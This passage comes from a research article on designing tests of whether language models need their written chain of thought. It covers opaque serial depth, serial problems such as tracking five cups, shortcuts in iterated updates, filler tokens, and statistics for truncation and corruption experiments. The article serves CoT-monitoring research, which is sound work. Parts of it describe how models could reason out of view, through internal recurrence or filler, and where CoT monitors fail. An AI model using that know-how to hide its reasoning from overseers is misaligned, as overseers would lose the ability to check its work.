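where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum length this comes to 4,490, and for the 27-billion-parameter model the limit is 11,662. These are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations for the smallest model, so a longer prompt hardly increases the depth.

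The depth of 4,490 is measured in single additions and multiplications inside the network. One step that a person would recognise may take hundreds of these, so the model may manage far fewer than 4,490 steps of reasoning without writing them out. A test designer therefore can't use the measure to work out how many shuffles are enough. It's better suited to comparing architectures. For example, if a model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing tokens, its opaque depth grows with every round, and it could work through a long serial problem without writing anything readable.

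The result also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that refines many tokens together over several rounds instead of writing them one by one. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives the model's depth as 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can read what passes between the rounds, and 28.6 times if they can't.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific rule, under which tokens count as readable if the model first learned to produce them from material that people understand and no later change turned them into a code for another kind of data. Ordinary further training doesn't change this, even if it makes the chain of thought hard to follow in practice. By this measure, the opaque serial depth of openly available models mostly follows their number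 of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that remains true, long serial problems should stay useful for testing even as models get better at almost everything else.

### An eight-step problem with a three-step solution

A problem can look serial without being so. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) gives the example of starting with *x* = 3 and three times replacing *x* with (83*x* + 15) mod 97, the remainder when 83*x* + 15 is divided by 97.

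| Update | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 × 3 + 15 = 264 | 70 |
| 2 | 83 × 70 + 15 = 5,825 | 5 |
| 3 | 83 × 5 + 15 = 430 | 42 |

Each row uses the remainder from the row above, so the problem seems to require three steps in order. But the first two updates combine into a single one:

$$83(83x+15)+15 = 6889x+1260 \equiv 2x+96 \pmod{97}$$

The sign ≡ means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by 97. With *x* = 3, the new formula gives 102, or 5 after subtracting 97, as in the table. Including the third update gives 69*x* + 29, which takes 3 to 42 in one step.

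The saving grows with the number of updates. Dhoot's hardest version starts at 94 and applies (15*x* + 87) mod 97 eight times. In the next table, each formula after the first is equivalent to applying the one above it twice.

| Updates covered | Combined formula (mod 97) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15*x* + 87 |
| 2 | 31*x* + 34 |
| 4 | 88*x* + 21 |
| 8 | 81*x* + 26 |

The last formula turns 94 into 74, the same result as eight separate updates, after only three rounds of combining. In principle, even the number of rounds need not grow. If the update is *ax* + *c*, then *k* updates give

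$$a^k x + c\,(a^{k-1}+\dots+a+1)$$

and a model could compute all the powers at the same time and then add them up. In the terms of group theory, these updates form a solvable group, and He and colleagues' list of TC⁰ problems includes combining the elements of any such group.

Two shuffles of five cups combine into a single shuffle, so combining pairs in parallel reduces eight shuffles to one in three rounds, and a thousand in ten. Nobody has found a method for five cups whose number of rounds stays the same however many shuffles there are. In a solvable group, the work breaks down into stages where order doesn't matter, so each stage amounts to counting. The permutations of four objects break down this way but those of five don't, so a test designer who wants the theoretical guarantee needs at least five cups.

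Li and colleagues used repeated squaring as one of their serial tasks, but their version allows a shortcut. They took remainders on division by a prime number *p*, so exponents that differ by a multiple of *p* − 1 give the same result (unless *p* divides the starting number). A model can therefore shrink the huge exponent that repeated squaring produces before calculating the result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't exactly meet the conditions under which theorists believe the problem to be hard.

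A model may not have learned a shortcut even when one exists, so finding that a model needs its CoT for Dhoot's eight updates still tells us something about that model. But the number of updates is not the number of sequential steps, and doubling the updates may make the problem only slightly harder.

### What rows of dots can add

The extra positions that filler tokens provide all go through the same layers at the same time, so they help with work that can be done in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* demonstrates this with the 3SUM puzzle. Given a list such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, the model must decide whether any three entries add up to 00 when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. In this list, 10, 73 and 27 do.

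A model can use one dot to add one pair of entries, such as 73 and 27, which make 90 when the digits are added without carrying. It can add the other pairs at other dots in the same layer, and the next layer can check whether a remaining entry completes one of the sums. A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters solved every puzzle with dots and failed without them. It learned to use the dots only after training on chains of thought that contained the same pairwise sums. Training on chains of thought with steps adapted to each puzzle, as in human reasoning, was not enough.

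Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, later proved that with enough filler, idealised transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that what such models can compute depends mainly on their depth and numerical precision, not their width.

Dots can be inefficient even where they could work in principle. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. An ordinary CoT only has to grow in proportion to the string's length, while a row of dots has to grow faster than any polynomial in that length. The proof assumes that each attention head attends to a single token, but real transformers can average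 over many, which makes counting easier.

Replacing the CoT with dots is therefore an especially important check for parallel problems. If the conjecture holds, no practical number of dots could replace the CoT on a long enough five-cup problem.

### Which problems should a test use?

Written reasoning has mostly helped where theory predicts it should. The survey *To CoT or Not to CoT?* found large gains mainly in maths and logic, and attributes much of the benefit to carrying out symbolic steps correctly. Its evidence dates from 2024, but newer models still depend heavily on their CoTs in competition mathematics. He et al. replaced the CoTs of four open reasoning models with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82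 points.

The table compares six families of problems. Its assessments of shortcuts and memorisation are based on the structure of the problems, so a researcher would still have to check these assessments for a particular model.

| Problem family | Kind of difficulty | How to make it harder | Likely shortcut | Risk of memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long addition | Parallel | More numbers or digits | Estimating the total and choosing the nearest option | Low with random numbers |
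| Multiplication | Parallel | More digits in both factors | Using only the last digits, if the question asks for a remainder | High for small factors, low for large random ones |
| Iterated updates | Often parallel in disguise | More updates, with a new rule each time | Combining the updates into one formula | Moderate if the rule and the range of values are small |
| Permutation tracking | Serial | More shuffles of at least five objects | Skipping shuffles that cancel out or don't move the object in question | Low with random shuffles |
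| Multi-hop facts | Knowledge, plus a few serial steps | More links between the facts | Linking the first fact directly to the answer | High |
| Competition mathematics | Mixed | Harder problems; no exact control | Recognising a familiar type of problem or guessing a plausible number | High for published problems |

More digits don't always make multiplication harder. In one of Dhoot's problems, the model has to find the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4. Because 100 is divisible by 4, only the last two digits of each factor matter. The remainders of 81 and 50 are 1 and 2, so the answer is 1 × 2 = 2. Dhoot's longest version, 42,098 × 4,657, is no harder if the model knows this trick. A designer can avoid this shortcut by asking for the full product or its middle digits.

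Problems that repeat the same update are easier to memorise than they look. If each update multiplies a number by one constant, adds another and takes the remainder after division by 97, the multiplier, the added constant and the starting value each have 97 possible values. That makes 912,673 different problems for any given number of updates, and a large model could in principle store all the answers. Eight arbitrary shuffles of five cups have 120⁸ possible sequences, or about 43 quadrillion, which is too many to store. Changing the multiplier and constant at each update also makes a table of answers impractical, though the updates can still be combined into a single update.

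Answering a multi-hop question requires a chain of facts. To name the capital of the country where the composer of *Carmen* was born, a model can go from *Carmen* to Bizet, to France, to Paris. But *Carmen* also premiered in Paris, so a model that associates the opera with the city can answer correctly without identifying its composer. A model that answers incorrectly may lack only one of the facts, which a researcher can check by asking about each link separately. Even if the model has all the facts, three or four lookups may fit into one forward pass.

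Permutation tracking is the best of these families for showing that a model needs its CoT, since researchers can lengthen the problems at will and generate new ones that no model has seen. But following cups is unlike most work that people want to oversee. Competition mathematics is closer to ordinary reasoning, but nobody can say how many sequential steps a problem requires. Without its CoT, Qwen3-32B still solved a third of MATH-500. He et al. interpret this share as what the model can do without serial computation. But a forward pass allows some sequential steps, and the model may have seen some problems in training.

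Dhoot's results are another reason not to rely on the problem family alone to judge whether a model needs a CoT. Most of the 11 models needed one for multi-digit multiplication, but Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not. Within a problem family, accuracy without a CoT changed little at the levels meant to be harder.

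## How do you choose the right difficulty for a given model?

A problem has the right difficulty if the model usually solves it with a CoT and almost never solves it without one. Researchers have to measure both accuracies on the model they want to test, because the same problem can be trivial for one model and impossible for another. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and made them answer immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 99.8% right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% and the open model GLM-5 got 12%. If GLM-5 can solve these problems with a CoT, they are good for testing it, but not for testing GPT-5.5, which can solve nearly all of them without one.

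A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Measure how often the model is right without a CoT, and try hard to raise that figure.
2. Ask for answers that are difficult to guess.
3. Keep the problems that the model usually solves with a CoT and rarely solves without one.
4. Collect new answers to these problems with the CoT intact, removed, replaced by filler, continued from an unaltered beginning, and continued from an error.
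5. Report the results separately for each level of difficulty, and for problems that the model originally got right and wrong.

### Measuring what the model can do without a CoT

A bad prompt can make a model look as if it needs its CoT. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the open model Kimi-K2.5 classified texts as positive or negative. It was right 79% of the time with a CoT and 3% of the time when told to answer directly. On maths problems, the figures were 96% and 2%. Stricter instructions to reply with a single word didn't help, and the paper concludes that the model can't answer correctly without reasoning in steps.

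But if the two labels are about equally common, random guessing would get half of the texts right. A model that scores 3% is probably either not giving a usable answer or reliably choosing the wrong one, and we wouldn't expect either if it only needed to reason before answering. When Baherwani and colleagues showed the same model ten solved examples before each question, it got 92% of four-digit multiplications right without a CoT. The tasks are different, so this doesn't directly refute the 2%, but it makes it hard to believe that the model is generally unable to answer without reasoning.

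Baherwani and colleagues took their arithmetic task from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who in 2025 measured how well models do mathematics without a CoT. Greenblatt first had to find problems that the models hadn't memorised. On several well-known collections, including past papers of the AIME, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without a CoT, and it did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems, so he took this as strong evidence of memorisation. He then assembled 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar sources, such as American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. On these, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose.

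To force an immediate answer, he showed the model ten problems with only their final answers, then started its reply with "Answer:", a technique called prefilling. The model then has to give the answer next, unless it ignores the format.

Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems this way. It solved 51% when the prompt repeated the problem five times, and also when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Dots or meaningless Latin text worked about as well. Greenblatt tried describing the numbers to the model in different ways, which made almost no difference, so the improvement probably didn't come from a hint in the prompt that the model should try harder. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the model solved 91%. The measured gain from reasoning is therefore 46 percentage points compared with the plain prompt, and 40 compared with the prompts that repeated the problem or added numbers.

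Effort made a larger difference on questions that link facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Greenblatt found that counting to 300 raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 46% to 60% on questions with two links, where GPT-4 had scored about 10%, and from 18% to 34% on questions with three. No model did much better than chance on questions with four. On questions that only required adding two numerical facts, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 65% to 85% when the prompt contained no solved examples but repeated the question five times.

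Only some kinds of filler help. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including random numbers, the digits of pi and lists of animals, on the open model Qwen3-235B. In multiplication, the most harmful kinds without solved examples were the most helpful with five or ten examples, and vice versa. For the newer Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced multiplication accuracy from 91% to almost zero because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. Someone who tried only one of these prompts without reading the outputs could badly underestimate the model.

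Trying many prompts and keeping the best score tends to overestimate the model's accuracy. If 17 prompts all have a true accuracy of 10% and a researcher tests each on 100 problems, the best will typically score about 15% by luck. The researcher should choose the prompt on one set of problems and measure its accuracy on another.

Answers after filler still count as answers without a CoT. The filler is the same for every problem, so nobody could learn about the model's reasoning from reading it. If a model can solve a problem after counting to 100, it doesn't need the content of a CoT for that problem. This holds whatever the filler does inside the model, which is still unclear. Baherwani and colleagues found in one experiment that filler helped even when they prevented the filler tokens from taking in any information from the question, so the model can't have been using those tokens to work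 on that particular problem.

The table gives some of their results. The filler consists of the numbers from 1 to 100, and each prompt contains ten solved examples.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 26% | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 57% | 72% | 82% |
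| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 92% | 66% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 62% | 96% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 33% | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 10% | 70% | 69% |

If the figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are right, both tasks went from mostly requiring a CoT to hardly ever requiring one within a few versions of the same company's models. The figures are somewhat uncertain because neither model allows prefilling. Opus 4.6 doesn't either, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may distort the results for all three. For example, a model may reason anyway on the problems it finds hard, and if the researchers leave out those responses, the rest will make the model look better than it is. Dhoot's finding that GPT-5.5 can do multi-digit multiplication without a CoT agrees with the table, though his problems allow a shortcut.

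Harder mathematics still seems to require a CoT. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview has a much longer time horizon in mathematics with a CoT than without one, but withheld the figures. The time horizon is how long people need for problems that the model solves half the time. Anthropic also believes that filler helps the model only to a limited extent, and only on work that can be done almost entirely in parallel. So some problems still require a strong model to write out its reasoning, but a problem set that was hard enough for last year's models may now be too easy.

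Prompts can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since training might bring out abilities that prompts don't. Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed the steps of the CoT a few at a time during training, until the model solved over half of the word problems in GSM8K without writing any steps. A claim that a model needs its CoT therefore applies only to that version of the model and the prompts people have tried on it.

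Researchers also have to decide how to handle missing answers. Dhoot measured the reasoning gain on coded hints, which he calls decode-necessity. His main results leave out responses where the model refused to commit to an answer or ran out of tokens. He then repeated the analysis with missing answers counted as wrong. The results mostly agreed, but the open models OLMo-3-32B and gpt-oss-120b seemed to need their CoTs more in the second analysis because they often gave no immediate answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash even seemed to do better without a CoT on eight repeated updates, because it often ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. It makes sense to report both analyses, along with the share of missing answers in each condition.

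### Making correct guesses rare

A model that can't solve a problem may still guess the answer. If it can solve a share *s* of the problems without a CoT and picks at random among *k* options on the rest, its no-CoT accuracy is

$$a = s + \frac{1-s}{k}$$

Each of Dhoot's hints points to one of four letters, so a model that can't decode any of them should still be right 25% of the time. Even if it gets every answer right with a CoT, the gain from reasoning can't exceed 75 percentage points. Subtracting the expected number of correct guesses corrects the average, but it doesn't identify which correct answers were guesses.

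Questions without answer options mostly solve this problem. Earlier tests by Anthropic used multiple-choice questions, which METR replaced with difficult maths questions whose answers are whole numbers. METR was concerned that a model might get a multiple-choice question wrong on the first attempt and guess correctly on the second, which would look as if something in the prompt had helped.

Free-form answers also make the effect of a corruption easier to detect. If the television question had asked for a number, the model could have answered 6%, and the researchers would have known that it carried the error through to its final answer.

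In the puzzle with five cups, the question "Which cup is the ball under?" gives a guesser a one in five chance of being right. Asking for the final order of all five cups reduces this to one in 120, or 0.8%. But the longer answer gives the model a few more forward passes while it writes, so a short answer with many possible values is better where the problem allows it.

Having many possible answers isn't enough if some are much more likely than others. A model may also link the first item in a question directly to the answer, as with *Carmen* and Paris. To rule this out, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training.

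Researchers can estimate how much guessing contributes by checking the model's immediate answers against the correct answers to other problems in the set. If its answer to one problem is correct for others unusually often, the set has too many similar answers. Greenblatt similarly designed his fact questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) set a stricter limit in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, counting a CoT as necessary only if the model would give the answer less than 1% of the time without it.

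### Finding the range between too easy and too hard

Suppose that a researcher asks a model for the order of five cups after different numbers of shuffles, and gets these invented results:

| Shuffles | No-CoT accuracy | Accuracy with CoT | Reasoning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 4 | 35% | 98% | 63 points |
| 8 | 2% | 96% | 94 points |
| 16 | 1% | 90% | 89 points |
| 64 | 1% | 40% | 39 points |
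| 256 | 1% | 3% | 2 points |

The problems with 8 and 16 shuffles are best for the test. With 256 shuffles, the gain from the CoT is as small as on a very easy problem, but here that's because the model gets the answer wrong whatever it writes. Removing the CoT only replaces one wrong answer with another. Inserting an error also has little effect, because the model's own CoT already contains errors.

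With 64 shuffles the test could still work, but the results would be harder to interpret. The model makes so many mistakes of its own that it may get the answer wrong even without the inserted error. If its answer changes after the error is inserted, another mistake may be the cause.

Some of the two-shuffle problems are worth keeping as a comparison. If removing the written reasoning has little effect with 2 shuffles and a large effect with 8, the difference can't be due to the subject or the wording, because the model and the kind of puzzle are the same.

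Real problems have no built-in measure of difficulty like the number of shuffles, and labels such as "level 3" can be wrong. Dhoot's levels barely affected accuracy without a CoT. They also made little difference with a CoT, because nearly every model was almost always right. A researcher can instead sort problems by the model's measured no-CoT accuracy, as long as the answers used for sorting are not reused in the final results.

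### How many trials show that a model can't do something

METR wanted maths questions that a model couldn't solve by itself, so that a correct answer would have to come from a clue in the prompt. It kept the questions that the model got wrong in all of ten trials. Ten failures sound convincing, but if the model's true success rate on a question is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

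$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails every trial, the 95% upper bound on its true solve rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The bound is 26% after ten trials, 3% after 100 and 1% after about 300. A question that the model solves one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing METR's filter, because the model could fail all ten trials by chance.

A filter of ten trials can't support a claim about any single question, since a model that fails all ten could still have a success rate as high as 26% on it. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers in METR's set came from lucky attempts, because most of the questions were probably much harder than that.

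A claim about the whole set takes fewer trials per problem. If a model answers 300 different problems once each and gets all of them wrong, its average accuracy on problems like these is probably below 1%. But there could still be a few problems in the set that it would often solve if it tried them repeatedly, so a researcher who wants to say that a particular CoT was necessary for a particular answer needs the 300 trials on that problem.

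If the answer is one token long and the model's probabilities are accessible, as they are for open models, the researcher can read off the probability of the correct answer after only one forward pass. Bürger and colleagues do this for their no-CoT condition, which lets them apply a 1% threshold without hundreds of samples for each question.

### Choosing problems on one set of answers and testing on another

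Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 problems 10% of the time without a CoT and 60% of the time with one, so the true gain is 50 points. For each problem, a researcher collects ten answers without a CoT and one with a CoT, then keeps the problem only if all ten were wrong and the one with a CoT was right. About 210 problems remain. On the answers used to choose them, accuracy is 0% without a CoT and 100% with one, an apparent gain of 100 points.

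The researcher's selection mostly reflects luck. If the model answers the same 210 problems again, it will be right about 10% of the time without a CoT and 60% with one. The fix is to discard the answers used for selection and collect new ones.

If the researcher doesn't do this, even a harmless change to the CoT will seem to lower accuracy. Suppose the inserted errors have no effect. The model continues its CoT and gets 60% right, as it would have without them, but compared with the 100% from the selection stage this looks like a loss of 40 points. This apparent loss makes the model appear to depend on its CoT, so a researcher who hopes to find dependence has a particular reason to check for it.

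Many studies keep only problems that the model originally got right, since an error can't spoil an answer that was already wrong. This is reasonable for one model, but it can distort a comparison between two. Suppose both models can solve 30 of 100 problems without a CoT. The weaker model solves 20% of the 70 that require one, and the stronger model solves 90%.

| | Right without needing a CoT | Right because of the CoT | Share of correct answers that didn't need a CoT |
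|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| Stronger model | 30 | 63 | 32% |

If a researcher removes the CoTs behind the correct answers, the weaker model will still give 68% of those answers and the stronger model only 32%. The weaker model seems to ignore its CoT twice as often, but only because it solved fewer of the hard problems. The comparison is fairer on problems that both models usually solve with a CoT and neither solves without one, though such problems can be scarce if the models differ greatly in ability.

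In his main tests with hints, Dhoot kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, because a model that doesn't know the answer may choose the hinted option by accident. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter roughly halved the rate at which the model seemed to follow complicated hints, but hardly changed the rate for simple ones. He reports the results both with and without the filter.

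### Running the test

Once the problems are fixed, the researcher collects new answers under five conditions.

| Condition | What the model does | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoT | Writes a new CoT and answers | Accuracy with a CoT |
| Removal | Answers at once, with the best no-CoT prompt | The reasoning gain |
| Filler | Answers after dots or numbers about as long as its usual CoT | Whether the extra tokens are enough by themselves |
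| Plain resampling | Continues from the beginning of an earlier CoT, left as it was | How often the answer changes by chance |
| Corruption | Continues from the same beginning with an error in the last sentence | The effect of the error, compared with plain resampling |

Researchers often leave out plain resampling, in which the model rewrites the rest of its CoT from an unaltered beginning. Some answers change by chance even then. If 8% of answers change with the unaltered beginning and 12% change when it contains an error, the error accounts for about four percentage points, but someone who ran only the test with the error would report 12.

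Both conditions have to start with the same CoT, cut at the same point. A CoT that was going well is likely to continue well, so accuracy after half of a correct CoT may be higher than accuracy from scratch. If a second model rewrites a sentence to add the error, it should also rewrite that sentence without an error for the plain-resampling condition. Otherwise the change of style could cause part of the effect.

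The filler should be about as long as the CoT it replaces, but very long filler can confuse a model. Greenblatt found that accuracy rose with more filler, then often fell when there was a lot of it. A run with shorter filler is therefore also worth including, and the better of the two results is the fairer measure of what the model can do without written reasoning.

For each condition and difficulty level, four numbers describe the outcome better than accuracy alone: the shares of problems on which the answer stayed right, went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right, and was wrong both times. For the last group, it's also useful to know whether the wrong answer changed. On LogiQA, these numbers would have shown whether the CoT was correcting some answers and making others wrong, or just moving the model from one wrong option to another.

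### Two problem sets compared

Suppose a model gets 98% of an easy set right with a CoT and 95% without one. On a hard set, it gets 90% right with a CoT and 10% without. The reasoning gain is 3 points on the easy set and 80 on the hard one. If the two sets are equally large and the researcher pools them, accuracy is 94% with a CoT and 52.5% without. The pooled gain is 41.5 points, which is far from the gain on either set.

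How many problems does it take to detect that removing the CoT lowers accuracy? For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real loss, the usual approximation for the number of problems in each condition is

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,a(1-a)+b(1-b)\,]}{(b-a)^2}$$

where *a* is the no-CoT accuracy and *b* is accuracy with a CoT. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, which comes from the chance of detection. For the easy set this gives

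$$n = \frac{7.84\,(0.0475+0.0196)}{0.0009} \approx 585$$

For the hard set, the approximation gives about 3, which is too few for it to be reliable. An exact test needs about 7. A handful of hard problems can therefore show the same thing as more than a thousand answers to easy ones (585 with a CoT and 585 without).

The figure of 585 applies when the two conditions use different problems. If the model answers the same problems both times, the researcher can look only at those where the outcome changed. About 260 problems are then enough in the best case, where removing the reasoning turns 3% of the answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. In Greenblatt's filler test, accuracy rose from 45% to 51% on 907 problems. He compared the same problems with and without filler and got a p-value of 0.0000004. With different problems in each condition, the p-value would have been about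 0.01.

Testing a model on 600 different problems is better than testing it on the same 60 ten times each. Repetition gives a more precise result for those 60, but they may be unusual, and you can't find that out by collecting more answers to them.

Seven problems can show that the model needs its CoT, but not how much damage an error does. For that, the researcher can compare the damage with the reasoning gain. If *d* is accuracy after corruption, the share of the gain that the model loses is

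$$S = \frac{b-d}{b-a}$$

If corruption lowers accuracy on the hard set to 30%, the share is (0.90 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.75. The error has removed three quarters of the accuracy gain from CoT. The remaining quarter may come from problems where the model repaired the error, so 0.75 doesn't mean that it ignored a quarter of its CoT. If plain resampling gives an accuracy other than 90%, that accuracy should replace *b* in the numerator, since only the difference between the corrupted and unaltered versions can be attributed to the error.

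With 100 problems in each condition, the uncertainty in the 0.75 is about 0.13 either way. The same ratio is nearly worthless on the easy set. If corruption lowers accuracy there from 98% to 96%, the ratio is 2/3, close to the hard set's result, but it comes from two problems in a hundred. Its uncertainty range is about −1 to 2.3, and with a gain this small even that range is only a rough guide. Bürger and colleagues face a similar difficulty with a ratio that measures how often a CoT mentions something that influenced the answer. They calculate it only where the influence changes how often the model gives that answer by more than 8 percentage points. A minimum gain, set before the researcher looks at the corruption results, would serve the same purpose here.

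The ratio also becomes hard to interpret when corruption lowers accuracy below the no-CoT level. If errors reduce accuracy on the easy set to 60%, the share is 0.38/0.03, or almost 13. The model can't have lost 13 times what its CoT gave it. It followed errors to wrong answers on problems it could have solved without the CoT, so it used a CoT that it mostly didn't need. On the hard set, a fall to 4% gives a share of only 1.08, but some of the lost answers are also ones the model could have reached without the CoT. In both cases the three accuracies are more informative than the ratio.

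## What happens when reasoning is cut short or corrupted on harder problems?

Most studies of harder problems compare easier and harder question sets instead of choosing problems by how much a model gains from its CoT. They generally find that cutting a CoT short or putting an error into it does more damage on the harder sets. A model's need for its CoT would explain this, but several of the results could also be explained by something else.

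### Forcing an early answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long CoT before answering: DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam collection. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Both sets offer four options per question.

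The researchers cut each CoT at many points and tried to find out in three ways which answer the model was heading for. They forced it to choose a letter immediately, as in early answering. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from the numbers inside its network. They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same part of the CoT and name the answer the text favoured, if any.

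On MMLU-Redux, the forced answers and the probe matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start, well before Gemini could identify it from the text. In 215 of R1's 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer at every step. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy for R1 and improved at a similar rate.

The table compares how fast the model's answer became readable with how fast the text revealed it. A value near zero means the two improved together.

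| Model and questions | Probe compared with Gemini | Forced answer compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The large values on the easier set were almost inevitable. The prompt told Gemini not to name an answer until the text favoured one, so Gemini's score had to start low and catch up, while the model's own answers started high and had little room to improve. R1's forced answers on GPQA-Diamond are more informative. They improved only as fast as the text did, so for many of these questions R1 did not have its answer before it wrote its reasoning.

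R1 already had some of its final GPQA answers at the start of the CoT. At that point, the probe and the forced answer both missed the final answer on about 40% of the questions, whereas two independent random guesses would both miss it 56% of the time. The contrast between the question sets was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose values fell only by about half.

Even when a model needs its CoT, a long stretch of it can be unnecessary. Stopping R1 on GPQA-Diamond as soon as the probe was 80% confident saved half of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens with the same loss of accuracy.

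The easier set also contained questions on which the CoT changed the answer. One asks what a command prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions handle the command differently, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. A researcher who labels whole question sets as easy or hard will misclassify questions like this one.

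Boppana and colleagues also compared R1 with four smaller models trained on its outputs, using the same MMLU-Redux questions. The best probe's accuracy at predicting the final answer, averaged over the whole CoT, was 55% for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for R1. This fits the idea that a weaker model more often needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer. But some of the difference may come from the probes, since those for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed at many layers.

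### The first right answer and the last change of answer

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, also forced early answers, but on mathematics. For CoTs that had led to a correct answer, they found the first step after which the forced answer was correct and counted all later steps as redundant. MATH-500 labels its problems from level 1 to level 5, so the results can be compared by difficulty.

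| Model | Redundant share, level 1 | Redundant share, level 5 | Steps to the first right answer, level 1 | Steps to the first right answer, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 58.9% | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% | 84.7% | 1.1 | 16.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 73.1% | 46.1% | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.9% | 82.6% | 1.0 | 30.5 |

Zhai and colleagues emphasise that the redundant share stays high even at level 5, but this share depends on how much a model writes after it has the answer. Qwen3 needed about one step on the easiest problems and 30 on the hardest. Its redundant share fell by only 11 percentage points because its chains of thought also got much longer.

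*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the share of the CoT that the model needs before its answer stops changing. The most common share was near zero for Natural Questions (a set of factual questions), about 80% for GSM8K and MATH-500, and close to 90% for GPQA and the AIME. The GSM8K result contrasts with that of Zhai and colleagues, who called between 68% and 93% of the CoT on that dataset redundant.

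The same CoT can count as mostly redundant or mostly necessary, depending on the measure. Suppose a researcher makes a model answer after each of ten steps, and it is right only after steps 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10. The first right answer comes after step 2, which makes the remaining 80% of the CoT redundant. But the answer keeps changing until step 8, so the model needed the first 80% of the CoT to settle on the right answer.

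Counting from the first right answer also counts lucky guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly at each cut, and the guesses are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one correct guess in 20 cuts. Lucky guesses are plausible in competition mathematics, where answers are often small whole numbers. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a CoT by the small model Qwen3-0.6B whose final answer, 80, doesn't follow from anything the model had written.

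In another result, the opening step of reasoning was enough for Qwen3-30B-Thinking to answer correctly on more than half of the MATH-500 problems it had solved. Luck can't explain this, because the reasoning was cut at only one point. Yet He and colleagues found that the similar Qwen3-32B solved only a third of MATH-500 when it had to answer immediately. One possible explanation is that a model can still do some working in its answer after its thinking ends. Boppana and colleagues prevented this by limiting the answer to one token.

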